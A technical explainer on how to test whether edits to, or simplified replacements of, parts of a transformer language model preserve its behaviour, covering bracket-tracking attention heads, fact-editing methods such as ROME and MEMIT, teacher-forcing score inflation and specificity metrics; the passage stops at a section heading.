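# Testing whether an edited or replaced neural network component keeps its claimed behaviour

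## What is changed, what is claimed, and how change is measured

A neural network, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists of many numbers set by a training process. To correct or understand a trained network, researchers often work on one part at a time. They change some of the part's numbers so that the network gives a new answer to a question, or they replace the part with something simpler, such as a short computer program. They then claim that the changed part does a stated job and that the rest of the network behaves as before. Such claims are easily worded so that nothing could refute them. For example, "The program does what the original part did" doesn't specify which inputs it covers or how large an error would count against it.

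### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the type of network used for language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A lookup table first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which takes the vector as input and adds its output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the *residual stream*. The stream does no processing of its own.

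A layer has two stages. In the notation of Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, slightly simplified, a residual vector $r$ becomes

$$\tilde r = r + \sum_h \mathcal{H}^h(r), \qquad r_{\text{next}} = \tilde r + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde r).$$

The terms $\mathcal{H}^h$ are *attention heads*, the only parts that move information from one position in the text to another. For each position $i$, a head computes weights $A_{ij}$ over the positions up to and including $i$. These weights sum to one and form the *attention pattern*. The head's output is $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$, where $x_j$ is the residual vector at position $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned tables of numbers called *weight matrices*. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. Elhage and colleagues point out that the pattern $A$, which determines where information comes from, is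 separable from $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what information is moved. A researcher can therefore replace one half of a head and leave the other unchanged.

The *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual vector into a score for each token, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

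Because these outputs are added together, researchers can replace a single head without changing how the others are computed. But the addition also makes results harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues studied how seven models, from 124 million to 7 billion parameters, predict the right number of closing parentheses. They found that many heads and neurons contribute to the answer independently, and that most of them are reliable only on a narrow range of inputs. Changing one such head may have very little effect because the others still contribute to the answer.

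### An example: the bracket head

Suppose a model trained on computer code has an attention head that attends to the most recent unclosed bracket. In `print(items[0`, that is the square bracket. After the closing `]`, it is the round one. The head's $W_V$ and $W_O$ carry the bracket's type forward, and later layers raise the probability of the matching closing bracket.

A researcher replaces the head's attention pattern with a short program. The program scans the text from left to right, adds each opening bracket to the top of a stack, removes the top one at each closing bracket, and gives all the attention weight to whatever is on top at the end. The model is bad at closing angle brackets in expressions like `List<String>`, so the researcher later adds `<` and `>` to the program's table of brackets.

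Each part of this invented example has a real counterpart. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial languages of nested brackets and found that the second layer attends to the most recent unmatched bracket. One head that Rai and colleagues examined in CodeLlama-7b, a code model, attends mainly to the unclosed parenthesis. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that imitate attention heads, then ran transformers with the programs in place. Like the invented program, theirs supply only the attention pattern. So after the angle-bracket edit, the head will attend to `<`, but its old $W_V$ and $W_O$ may carry nothing useful about that symbol.

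### Edits, substitutes and ablations

A *targeted edit* is meant to alter one named behaviour and nothing else. In work on factual knowledge it usually takes the form of a small matrix $\Delta$ added to an existing weight matrix $W$. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, write the aim that many of these methods share as choosing the $\Delta$ that minimises

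$$\sum_{i}\|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{j}\|\Delta k_j\|^2 .$$

Here $k_i$ is the vector that reaches $W$ when the text mentions the fact to be changed, and $m_i$ is the output that would lead to the new answer. The vectors $k_j$ come from unrelated text. The second sum penalises any change in the output of $W$ for these vectors, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. These vectors are only a sample of what the edit should leave alone, so testing is needed to find out whether the protection extends beyond them.

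A *substitute*, by contrast, changes how a component produces its behaviour but should leave the behaviour itself the same. Examples are the bracket program and the low-rank projection that Friedman and colleagues used, which keeps only a few directions of the vectors a head uses to compute its attention pattern.

*Ablation* is the usual control for both. The researcher removes a component's contribution and sees what gets worse. Zero-ablation sets the contribution to zero. Mean-ablation fixes it at its average, which often disrupts later layers less. If a component outputs roughly 5 on every input, later layers have adapted to that 5, and changing it to zero disrupts them even if the component carried no information. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mean-ablated everything except a small circuit to test whether the circuit was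 sufficient for a task, then mean-ablated only the circuit to test whether it was necessary. They acknowledge that mean-ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

Without this control, a good result for a substitute can mean very little. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads with programs, in order of how well the programs fitted them. In TinyLlama-1.1B, deleting the heads did no more harm than replacing them until roughly a quarter of all heads had been removed. They suspect that those first heads contribute almost nothing, in which case replacing them would preserve the model's behaviour whatever the programs did.

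### Stating the claim in full

Write $f$ for the original model and $f'$ for the changed one. Each takes a text $x$ and returns probabilities for the next token. The *target set* $T$ holds the inputs on which the change should alter the output, and the *non-target set* $N$ holds those on which the output should stay the same. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) calls the target set the editing scope, and counts an edit as successful if it adjusts the model inside the scope and leaves it unaltered outside. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) adds a category of hard out-of-scope inputs, which look like target inputs but are not. For the angle-bracket edit, `Map<String, Integer` belongs to $T$ because a `>` should follow. The fragment `if (a < b` belongs to $N$, and is a hard case because the same symbol there means "less than". A plain substitute should not alter the output on any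 input, so its $T$ is empty.

A testable claim of preserved behaviour has five parts: the component, the behaviour, the domain of inputs, any further interventions on the network, and the tolerance. For example, a claim about the unedited bracket program might be that it can replace the attention pattern of head 3 in layer 6 (component) when the model chooses closing brackets (behaviour) in Java functions nested at most three deep (domain), with the rest of the network running as usual (further interventions). Under this claim, the model's top prediction will match the original model's at 98% or more of these positions (tolerance).

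If a claim has no stated domain, a critic can count a failure at nesting depth twelve as a refutation, a defender can reply that the claim doesn't cover that depth, and there is no way to decide between them. Without a stated tolerance, the same dispute arises over a single mismatch in a thousand. If the claim is only that "the model keeps a pile of open brackets", with no component named, there is no place to intervene, and almost any result is compatible with it.

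Anyone claiming that a program is faithful to a head has to specify the behaviour they mean, because the two attention patterns can differ at many positions while the predicted closing bracket stays the same. Friedman and colleagues measured both the distance between the attention patterns and the agreement of the final predictions. People most easily forget to specify the further interventions. Other heads may produce the right bracket regardless of the program when the whole network is running, and the same program may fail when those heads are ablated. Two careful testers could therefore report opposite results for the same claim if it doesn't specify which interventions it covers.

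An experiment by Gao and colleagues illustrates all five parts. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, and extracted a circuit for each of 20 tasks. The components are the circuit's nodes. One of the behaviours is closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the domain is a set of prompts constructed for that task. Every node outside the circuit stays mean-ablated, and the circuit must reach a task loss (the size of its prediction error) of 0.15. For the quotation-mark task, 12 nodes and 9 connections were enough. This result does not show how those 12 nodes behave in other kinds of text, and Gao and colleagues found that only some of them keep exactly the same meaning across the whole training distribution.

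### Four measures of change

*Accuracy* is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. *Perplexity* measures how well the model predicts a given text. It is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the text, so lower is better. A model that gave every token in the text a probability of one half would score 2. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these capability metrics, because each describes one model on its own. Distance metrics compare two models directly.

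The difference matters because opposite changes can cancel out in a capability score. Suppose $f$ gives two successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and $f'$ gives them 0.25 and 1. Both have a perplexity of 2. Dutta and colleagues found the same effect in language models whose weights they had stored at lower numerical precision. Across seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Unchanged accuracy is therefore weak evidence that swapping a component left the model's behaviour unchanged.

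The simplest distance metric is the *same-prediction rate*, the share of inputs on which $f$ and $f'$ give the highest probability to the same token. Two literatures arrived at it separately. Friedman and colleagues use it to score simplified attention heads. The survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) defines the locality of an edit as the same quantity, the expected agreement between the edited and original models on out-of-scope inputs.

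*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) also registers changes that leave the top token in place. For one position, with $P$ the original model's distribution and $Q$ the changed model's,

$$D_{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)} .$$

If the possible next tokens are `)`, `]` and `}`, with $P = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $Q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, the three terms are $0.7\ln 1.4 \approx 0.236$, $0.2\ln 0.667 \approx -0.081$ and $0.1\ln 0.5 \approx -0.069$. They add up to about 0.085 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Exchanging $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.092, so the direction has to be stated. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, weights the sum by the original model's probabilities to measure how far the change disturbs that model's decisions. Felicio also gives both models the same preceding text at every position. If each model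 continued its own output, a single early disagreement would leave them predicting continuations of different texts.

KL divergence does not determine whether the top token changes. In the example above, `)` remains the most likely token. If instead $P = (0.45, 0.40, 0.15)$ and $Q = (0.40, 0.45, 0.15)$, the divergence is only about 0.006 nats, a fourteenth of the earlier value, but the top token changes from `)` to `]`. Felicio compared KL divergence with the share of changed top tokens in 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. The share was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, but the constant of proportionality varied fourfold between models and texts. The share followed *total variation* (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) much more closely, at a median ratio of 1.05. None of those copies came from a targeted edit, so the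 ratio may not hold for targeted edits. Reporting the same-prediction rate alongside the KL divergence is safer than inferring one from the other.

### Three tests that can each fail alone

Let $f'$ be the code model with the edited bracket program in place. The first test, efficacy, checks whether $f'$ outputs `>` where it should on inputs from $T$. The second, specificity, measures how well $f'$ agrees with $f$ on ordinary non-target text, meaning prose and everyday code of the kind used to build the program, including comparison signs. The third measures agreement with $f$ out of distribution, on deeper nesting and on programming languages that the program's author never used. Its inputs contain no angle brackets or comparison signs, so it tests the program rather than the new table entry. The second and third tests should also be run on the program before the edit, to show whether the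 replacement or the edit caused a disagreement.

An edit that does nothing fails only the first test. If the head's old weight matrices carry no information about `<`, the edited model still fails to write `>` and agrees with the original everywhere else. Liu and colleagues found something similar when comparing ten editing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On a dataset of counterfactual statements, the WISE method produced the wanted answer 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.6% before any edit, while the top token on non-target questions stayed the same in 97.7% of cases.

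If the program now treats every `<` as an opening bracket, only specificity suffers. Type parameters close correctly, and deeply nested code without the symbol is unaffected. But in `if (a < b` the program points to the comparison sign instead of the round bracket, and the closing `)` may never appear. In experiments with real edits, the method PMET reached 93.2% efficacy on a question-answering dataset but kept the original top token on only 13.1% of non-target questions. On the counterfactual dataset it kept 61.2%, so the figure depends heavily on which non-target inputs the tester picks. This is one of several weaknesses in how the field measures specificity. These experiments cover the first two tests but not the third.

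A change can fail the third test alone. Suppose the program stores only the last three open brackets. If the Java functions used to build it never nest deeper than three, it matches the head on all of them, the angle-bracket edit works, and the change does no harm on everyday code. At depth five, however, the program no longer has a record of the outermost brackets. Friedman and colleagues found a real gap of this kind when they reduced a head's vectors to four dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures seen in training, but its predictions differed considerably on unseen structures, which the original handled almost perfectly.

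The third test uses the original model as its standard, including the model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues traced a circuit that estimates nesting depth by averaging over the preceding text. From this they predicted that in a very long nested list the average would become diluted, and the model would close one bracket where it should close two. A program that tracked open brackets with a stack would correctly close both, but it should fail the test on long lists because it would not reproduce the model's error.

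## Whether a targeted edit works beyond the prompts used to make it

Suppose a researcher edits a language model so that it answers the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with "Horacio Coppola". Asking the same question again and getting the right name shows only that the edit changed the model's reply to that exact wording. Users will word the question differently, ask it in the middle of a conversation, or ask where Stern's husband was born. Whether the edit still works in those cases depends partly on how the researcher computed the edit.

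### How locate-then-edit methods change a fact

*Locate-then-edit* methods treat an MLP layer as a memory that returns a stored value when a matching key arrives. Meng and colleagues introduced the two best-known ones, ROME in 2022 and MEMIT in 2023. ROME writes one fact into one layer. MEMIT writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Many later methods follow the same four steps:

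1. Choose a token and a layer. The researcher alters the model's internal vector at different tokens and layers, and looks for the place where this steers the answer most effectively. According to Liu and colleagues, that is often the last token of the subject's name (here "Stern") at an MLP layer.
2. Read the key. The researcher runs the question through the model and records $k$, the vector that reaches the weight matrix $W$ at that token.
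3. Compute the desired output. With all weights fixed, an optimiser searches for a vector $m$ that makes the model answer "Horacio Coppola" when it takes the place of $Wk$.
4. Solve for a weight change $\Delta$ that maps $k$ to $m$ and has little effect on other keys.

The last step minimises the objective given earlier, with its penalty $\lambda$ on changes to protected keys, which typically come from a sample of Wikipedia text. Put the keys of all the facts to be changed side by side as the columns of a matrix $K_I$, their desired outputs as the columns of $M_I$, and the protected keys as the columns of $K_J$. The objective then becomes

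$$\|(W+\Delta)K_I - M_I\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\|\Delta K_J\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Liu and colleagues give the solution in closed form:

$$\Delta^* = (M_I - WK_I)\,K_I^{\top}\,\bigl(K_IK_I^{\top} + \lambda K_JK_J^{\top}\bigr)^{-1}.$$

The superscript $\top$ means that a matrix's rows and columns are swapped, and $-1$ marks an inverse. $M_I - WK_I$ is the gap between the outputs the researcher wants and those $W$ gives now. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives $\Delta(K_IK_I^{\top} + \lambda K_JK_J^{\top}) = (M_I - WK_I)K_I^{\top}$, and multiplying both sides on the right by the inverse of the matrix in parentheses after $\Delta$ gives the formula.

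With a single fact, it is easy to work out what the edit does to any other input. Write $C$ for $K_JK_J^{\top}$ and assume that it has an inverse. If some text sends the vector $k'$ into $W$, the edit adds

$$\Delta k' = (m - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{\lambda + k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

to the output. Every input gets the same push, $m - Wk$, multiplied by a number that depends on how closely $k'$ resembles $k$. For the edited prompt itself, that number is close to 1 as long as $\lambda$ is small compared with $k^{\top}C^{-1}k$. A reworded question still contains "Stern", so its vector at that token is probably similar and the push nearly as strong. A question that never names her may produce no similar vector at the edited layer, and then the edit does almost nothing.

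The direction in which a fact is queried also matters. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that later methods in this family have refined the update rule, but the model still reads the subject from the preceding text and predicts the answer to its right. The objective doesn't cover a reverse question such as "Who was Horacio Coppola's wife?"

### Harder questions than the edited one

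The easiest test of efficacy is to ask the edited question again. A paraphrase test changes the wording, for instance to "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" A context test puts the question inside longer text, such as a task instruction or an unrelated paragraph. In a free-generation test, the model writes the whole answer from its own earlier tokens and must stop by itself, so a reply that begins with the right name can fail if it continues with a false statement. The hardest tests ask about facts that follow from the edited one. For example, a model edited to name Coppola as Stern's husband should also answer that her husband was born in Buenos Aires.

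Adding unrelated text before a prompt seems to weaken an edit more than rewording the prompt does. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, applied six editing methods to three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Under the field's usual scoring, the methods averaged about 96% on the edited prompts. On the prompts meant to test generalisation, they averaged 79.2% on ZsRE, a set of factual questions, and 40.5% on CounterFact, a set of false statements for the model to adopt. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, explain that these CounterFact prompts put irrelevant text before the statement instead of directly paraphrasing it. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

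### Why teacher forcing inflates success

The usual scoring also relies on *teacher forcing*. The tester appends the correct answer to the question and runs the model once over the whole text. The model predicts each answer token from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. The score is the share of answer tokens it predicts correctly.

For example, suppose the target answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with each word counted as one token. If the edit has failed and the model's first choice is "Albert", the first token is marked wrong. But the tester then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" a likely next word, and "Röntgen" is even likelier after "Wilhelm Conrad". The model scores two out of three, although on its own it would have answered "Albert Einstein".

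Teacher forcing can inflate the score only when the test gives partial credit, so that a model can get at least one token wrong and still earn credit for later ones. If all three predictions are right under teacher forcing, a model that always picks its most likely token will also write all three unaided, because it produces the same tokens that the tester would have supplied.

Even unedited models can get much of this credit. Liu and colleagues selected ZsRE questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered inconsistently with the dataset. Under teacher forcing, the model still predicted 37.6% of the answer tokens correctly, though it never matched a whole answer. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the same model scored 45.7% on the new facts under teacher forcing before any editing, compared with 18.1% when it had to generate the answers itself. An edit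 that changed nothing could therefore score 45% on the teacher-forced test.

Teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token with the correct preceding text in view, can distort editing as well as testing. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) examines methods that write several facts into a model from a passage of free text. During editing, the earlier part of the passage can make a new fact a plausible continuation, so the prediction error understates how much the model still has to learn. Edited models then struggle to recall the facts without the passage, especially those that came late in it.

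### From 96% to 38.5%

Yang, Sun and colleagues built the QAEdit benchmark to measure how well edits correct a model's real mistakes. It contains 19,249 questions in ten subject categories, including the Grete Stern question. The questions come from Natural Questions (a set of Google searches), TriviaQA and SimpleQA. GPT-4 extracted each question's subject and paraphrased the question.

They tested ROME (in a corrected variant), MEMIT and four methods of other kinds. FT-M fine-tunes selected weights on the new answer. MEND trains a second network to predict the weight change. GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory and leave the original weights unchanged. They edited Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, but didn't use MEND on Llama-3-8b because it doesn't work with that model. For QAEdit, they used only questions that the unedited model had answered wrongly, and they made each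 edit separately on a fresh copy of the model.

On Llama-2-7b-chat, the edited model answered 38.5% of these questions correctly on average, compared with around 96% in earlier work. FT-M did best with 61.1%, followed by ROME with 58.5%, while GRACE scored 1.2%.

Most of the drop came from the way of testing, rather than from the new questions being harder. Yang, Sun and colleagues scored all three datasets both ways. Under the usual scoring, the average across methods and models was 95.6% on QAEdit, the same as on ZsRE. Under realistic scoring, the averages fell to 38.9% on QAEdit, 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact.

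Their realistic test differs from the usual one in four ways. A task instruction precedes the question, the model generates freely, and a second language model (GPT-4o-mini) judges whether the answer is correct. Generation also runs until the model produces a stop signal, such as a full stop or a line break, whereas the usual test makes the output exactly as long as the correct answer. Experiments on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions varied these choices separately, and the results can be arranged in one sequence. Each row below keeps the changes above it and adds one more.

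| Test conditions | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing, token matching | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Task instruction added | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| Free generation, cut at the length of the correct answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| Language model as judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
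| Model stops by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

ROME loses 5.5 points from adding the task instruction, 7.9 from free generation, 6.8 from using the stricter judge and 22.7 from letting the model stop on its own. The instruction only tells the model to answer the question. Such instructions usually improve the unedited Llama-3-8b's results, so the 5.5-point loss suggests that the edits depend on the exact form of the prompt.

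The effect of each choice depends on the others, so these are not fixed shares of the total. Without the task instruction, free generation lowers ROME's score by only 1.8 points, but natural stopping lowers it by 47.6. The sizes are also rough. On the full set of 10,467 questions, ROME scored 69.1% on the realistic test instead of 55.6%, a difference too large for random sampling to explain.

Natural stopping has the largest effect on ROME, and it exposes more than one kind of failure, which a single accuracy figure doesn't separate. One edited model gave the new fact, "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but kept repeating it. Another correctly answered "April 1st" to a question about April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Both replies are useless to someone who wants a clean answer, but only the second contradicts the new fact, which suggests that the edit failed to convey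 it.

The choice of judge can also raise or lower the measured success rate. Gu and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with AlphaEdit, a locate-then-edit method that restricts $\Delta$ to directions with almost no effect on protected keys. The edited model's freely generated answers matched the reference exactly in 78.0% of cases, while a language model judged 84.4% correct. For RLEdit, which trains an editing network by reinforcement learning, exact matching gave 72.5% and the language model 58.9%. They consider language-model judges unreliable here because the correct answers usually have fewer than five tokens, while the outputs can run to hundreds. However, exact matching rejects correct synonyms.

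### Methods tested under free generation

More recent methods have closed much of the gap on the edited prompts. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, Jung, Son and Lim (2026) introduce GLIME, which trains the edited layers jointly on the new fact, a sample of earlier edits, and pairs of better and worse responses to unrelated requests. They applied a whole dataset of edits one after another to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On the edited prompts, AlphaEdit scored 91.2% under teacher forcing and 60.4% under free generation, while GLIME scored 93.7% and 83.0%. On reworded questions under free generation, GLIME scored 80.0% and AlphaEdit 51.4%. However, the advantage depends on the model and the data. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ZsRE, GLIME dropped from 94.8% to 41.7%.

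Yang, Tang and colleagues went further with ordinary fine-tuning. Earlier editing studies had trained on each fact until the model reproduced it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Their method, LocFT-BF, goes through the whole set several times in small batches and usually changes a single MLP matrix. After 3,000 edits, it answered between 98.9% and 99.7% of the edited prompts correctly under free generation, across three models and three datasets. AlphaEdit scored 64.5% on ZsRE with Llama-3-8B and 2.7% with Qwen2.5-7B. LocFT-BF needs access to the accumulated edits because the researcher retrains on the enlarged set whenever a new one arrives. At this scale, retraining takes less than a second per edit.

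LocFT-BF scores much lower on other wordings of the edited prompts, from 75.8% on ZsRE with Llama-3-8B down to 11.8% on CounterFact with Qwen2.5-7B. When Yang, Tang and colleagues wrote 100,000 facts into a 72-billion-parameter model, it correctly answered 99.8% of the edited prompts but 57.6% of the paraphrases. They attribute the gap partly to training on only one question per fact, and report large gains from adding varied contexts to the training data.

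*KLOD* (2026) found the same pattern with other methods. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, four of the tested configurations gave the right answer to at least 99.6% of the edited prompts, but to between 48.0% and 61.6% of the rephrased ones. One of the four, LocFT-BF, scored 53.0% on the rephrased prompts. Its developers had measured 33.2% for the same model, dataset and number of edits, so a difference of a few points between methods in separate papers is little evidence that one is better.

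An edit that works when the model generates text may not work in a multiple-choice format either. Gu and colleagues asked edited models to choose between the old answer and the new one, with or without an "uncertain" option. Models that generated the new answer often failed to choose it. In one example, a model wrote "DC Universe" after the edit but picked the old answer, "New Gods", from the list. Gu and colleagues conclude that the edit mimics the target output without replacing what the model had stored. A more modest reading is that the edit doesn't carry over to this format. The question includes the old answer, which may be enough to make the model choose it again.

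Jung and colleagues saw a similar split when they removed the training on response pairs from GLIME. The free-generation score on the edited prompts barely changed, from 83.0% to 82.6%, but accuracy on four-choice questions about the same facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model was either systematically choosing wrong answers or failing to give a valid choice.

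### Facts that follow from the edited one

Two benchmarks, MQuAKE (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) and RippleEdits (Cohen and colleagues, 2024), established the practice of testing an edit's consequences. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes RippleEdits as the first systematic evaluation of how an edit spreads to related facts. MQuAKE uses multi-hop questions, which *Reason-KE++* (2025) defines as chains of facts in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next, so that changing any link can change the final answer. For example, "In which city was Grete Stern's husband born?" has two links, from Stern to her husband, Coppola, and from Coppola to Buenos Aires.

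RippleEdits divides the consequences of an edit into several types. *Logical generalisation* covers facts that the edit directly implies, such as that Coppola's wife is Stern. The first kind of *compositionality* continues from the new answer, for example by asking where Stern's husband was born. The second kind starts from someone else connected to Stern. She ran a photography studio with Ellen Auerbach, so a question could ask who the husband of Auerbach's studio partner is. *Subject aliasing* replaces the subject's name with another name for the same person or thing.

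*SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 separate edits to facts about well-known subjects. On logical generalisation, MEMIT scored 18.8%, AlphaEdit 21.0% and the new SUIT method 25.7%. On questions that continue from the new answer, they scored 25.6%, 48.2% and 49.7% respectively. All three scored zero on questions that start from a different subject. On aliases, AlphaEdit and SUIT scored 100% and MEMIT 13.1%. With so few edits, the perfect scores and zeros may partly reflect the make-up of the test. ChainEdit calls logical generalisation the hardest category, but here all three methods did worse on questions that start from a different subject.

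The zeros are still what we would expect from the formula for $\Delta k'$. The question about Auerbach's studio partner never includes the word "Stern", so the model may work out who is meant only in a layer later than the edited one. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) lists this "hopping-too-late" problem among the reasons ROME fails on two-link questions, along with overfitting to the edited prompt. Its proposed remedy, Redundant Editing, writes the fact into several layers. This raised accuracy on two-link questions by 15.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 96%, which implies a rise from about 16% to about 32%. The model still answers most of these questions incorrectly, and the paper describes a trade-off between multi-hop accuracy and specificity.

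Jung and colleagues report even lower figures after long runs of edits. On a corrected version of MQuAKE, GLIME answered 18.4% of the multi-hop questions and AlphaEdit 7.9%, although both reproduced most of the edited facts in free generation. Even correct answers may not involve any reasoning. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) found that in 1,852 of the 3,000 cases in one version of MQuAKE, the new object of an edited fact is itself the answer to the multi-hop question. If that object is "Horacio Coppola", a model that had merely become more likely to output the name would answer correctly without following the chain of facts.

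A higher score may come from an easier test. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports an average score 9.4% higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier method on 200 MQuAKE questions that each require a chain of two to four facts, and the advantage grows as the chain gets longer. But the method receives the other changed facts in the chain as further edits, so it doesn't have to infer them. The score also counts a success whenever the new answer is more probable than the old one, so a model can pass while giving a third, wrong answer the highest probability.

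## Measuring damage to behaviour the edit should leave alone

After editing a model to give a different name for Grete Stern's husband, a researcher also has to find out whether its other answers have stayed the same. Nobody can check them all, so researchers ask the edited model a sample of non-target questions and compute a specificity score. Most published scores compare the edited model with an answer key rather than with the unedited model, which can hide a lot of damage.

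### Three scores that rely on an answer key

Liu and colleagues describe three common scores. One of their example questions is "Who played Desmond Doss' father in Hacksaw Ridge?", and the reference answer is "Hugo Weaving". *S-accuracy* (sample accuracy) counts the model's answer as correct only if it is exactly that string. *T-accuracy* is the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly under teacher forcing, where it is given the correct preceding tokens.

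*C-accuracy* (contrastive accuracy) is for datasets of false statements, such as CounterFact. Suppose an edit changes Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The tester asks the edited model where someone else at the Illinois institute, say Mike, works. If the model gives "Illinois Institute of Technology" a higher probability than "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the fact about Mike counts as preserved.

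All three scores use the answer key as a stand-in for the model's answers before the edit, but the two often differ. Liu and colleagues put 2,000 specificity questions from ZsRE to the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had another language model compare its answers with the key. Only about 33% agreed. Even on those questions, S-accuracy was 0.5% before any edit, which left it almost no room to fall, because the model rarely words a correct answer exactly as the key does.

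The second fault is that teacher forcing gives credit for predictable answer tokens. T-accuracy was 40.6% on the questions that the unedited model answered correctly, only three points higher than on the rest. An edit could therefore remove a fact from the model and barely change the score.

The third fault is that these scores reduce every result to right or wrong, while an edit can shift probabilities by any amount. C-accuracy detects only a shift towards one particular wrong answer. If the edited model replies that Mike works at a bakery, the fact still counts as preserved as long as the Illinois institute remains more probable than the Massachusetts one.

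### Comparing the model before and after the edit

Liu and colleagues propose leaving out the key and comparing the edited model with the original. They run both models on the same question and take each one's probabilities for the first token of the reply. They then compute the KL divergence between the two distributions and the *top-k agreement*, which is the share of the original model's $k$ most likely tokens that are also among the edited model's $k$ most likely. For $k=1$, top-k agreement is the same-prediction rate.

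To see which scores respond to real changes, they used MEMIT to write 2,000 ZsRE facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct at once, and repeated this with different values of $\lambda$ (a smaller $\lambda$ protects other keys less).

| $\lambda$ | T-accuracy | KL divergence | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38.5% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 39.4% | 0.046 | 82.6% |
| 150,000 | 42.2% | 0.448 | 56.0% |
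| 15,000 (usual value) | 43.4% | 0.659 | 43.6% |
| 1,500 | 43.1% | 0.761 | 38.4% |
| 150 | 42.9% | 1.032 | 29.4% |

At the usual value of $\lambda$, T-accuracy is 4.9 points higher after the edits than before, although the model's first token has changed on more than half of the questions. Judging by T-accuracy alone, the edits seem to have improved the model's unrelated knowledge. The contrast is greater with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where T-accuracy rose from 38.6% to 45.8% but the top token stayed the same on only 13.2% of questions.

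The rise probably occurred because 2,000 short question-and-answer pairs teach the model to reply with a bare name, which is how the key is written. S-accuracy also rose, from 0.2% to 5.2%. If this explanation is right, the new measures also have a weakness. A model that used to begin with "The father was played by" and now begins with "Hugo" has changed its first token without losing the fact. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single position can't account for other valid ways of answering. A large KL divergence shows that behaviour changed, but someone has to read the answers to find out whether the model lost knowledge.

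The choice of score also affects which method looks best. After the same 2,000 edits, AlphaEdit had a higher T-accuracy than MEMIT (45.3% against 43.3%), but it kept the original top token on fewer questions (32.6% against 46.0%). AdaEdit had the highest T-accuracy of the ten methods tested (48.0%), but it kept the original top token on 13.8% of questions.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether each score ranks the ten methods similarly on ZsRE and CounterFact. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. $\tau$ was 0.97 for the top token and 0.75 for KL divergence. It was 0.28 for S-accuracy and −0.09 for the teacher-forced scores (T-accuracy on ZsRE, C-accuracy on CounterFact).

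### How protecting one input can harm another

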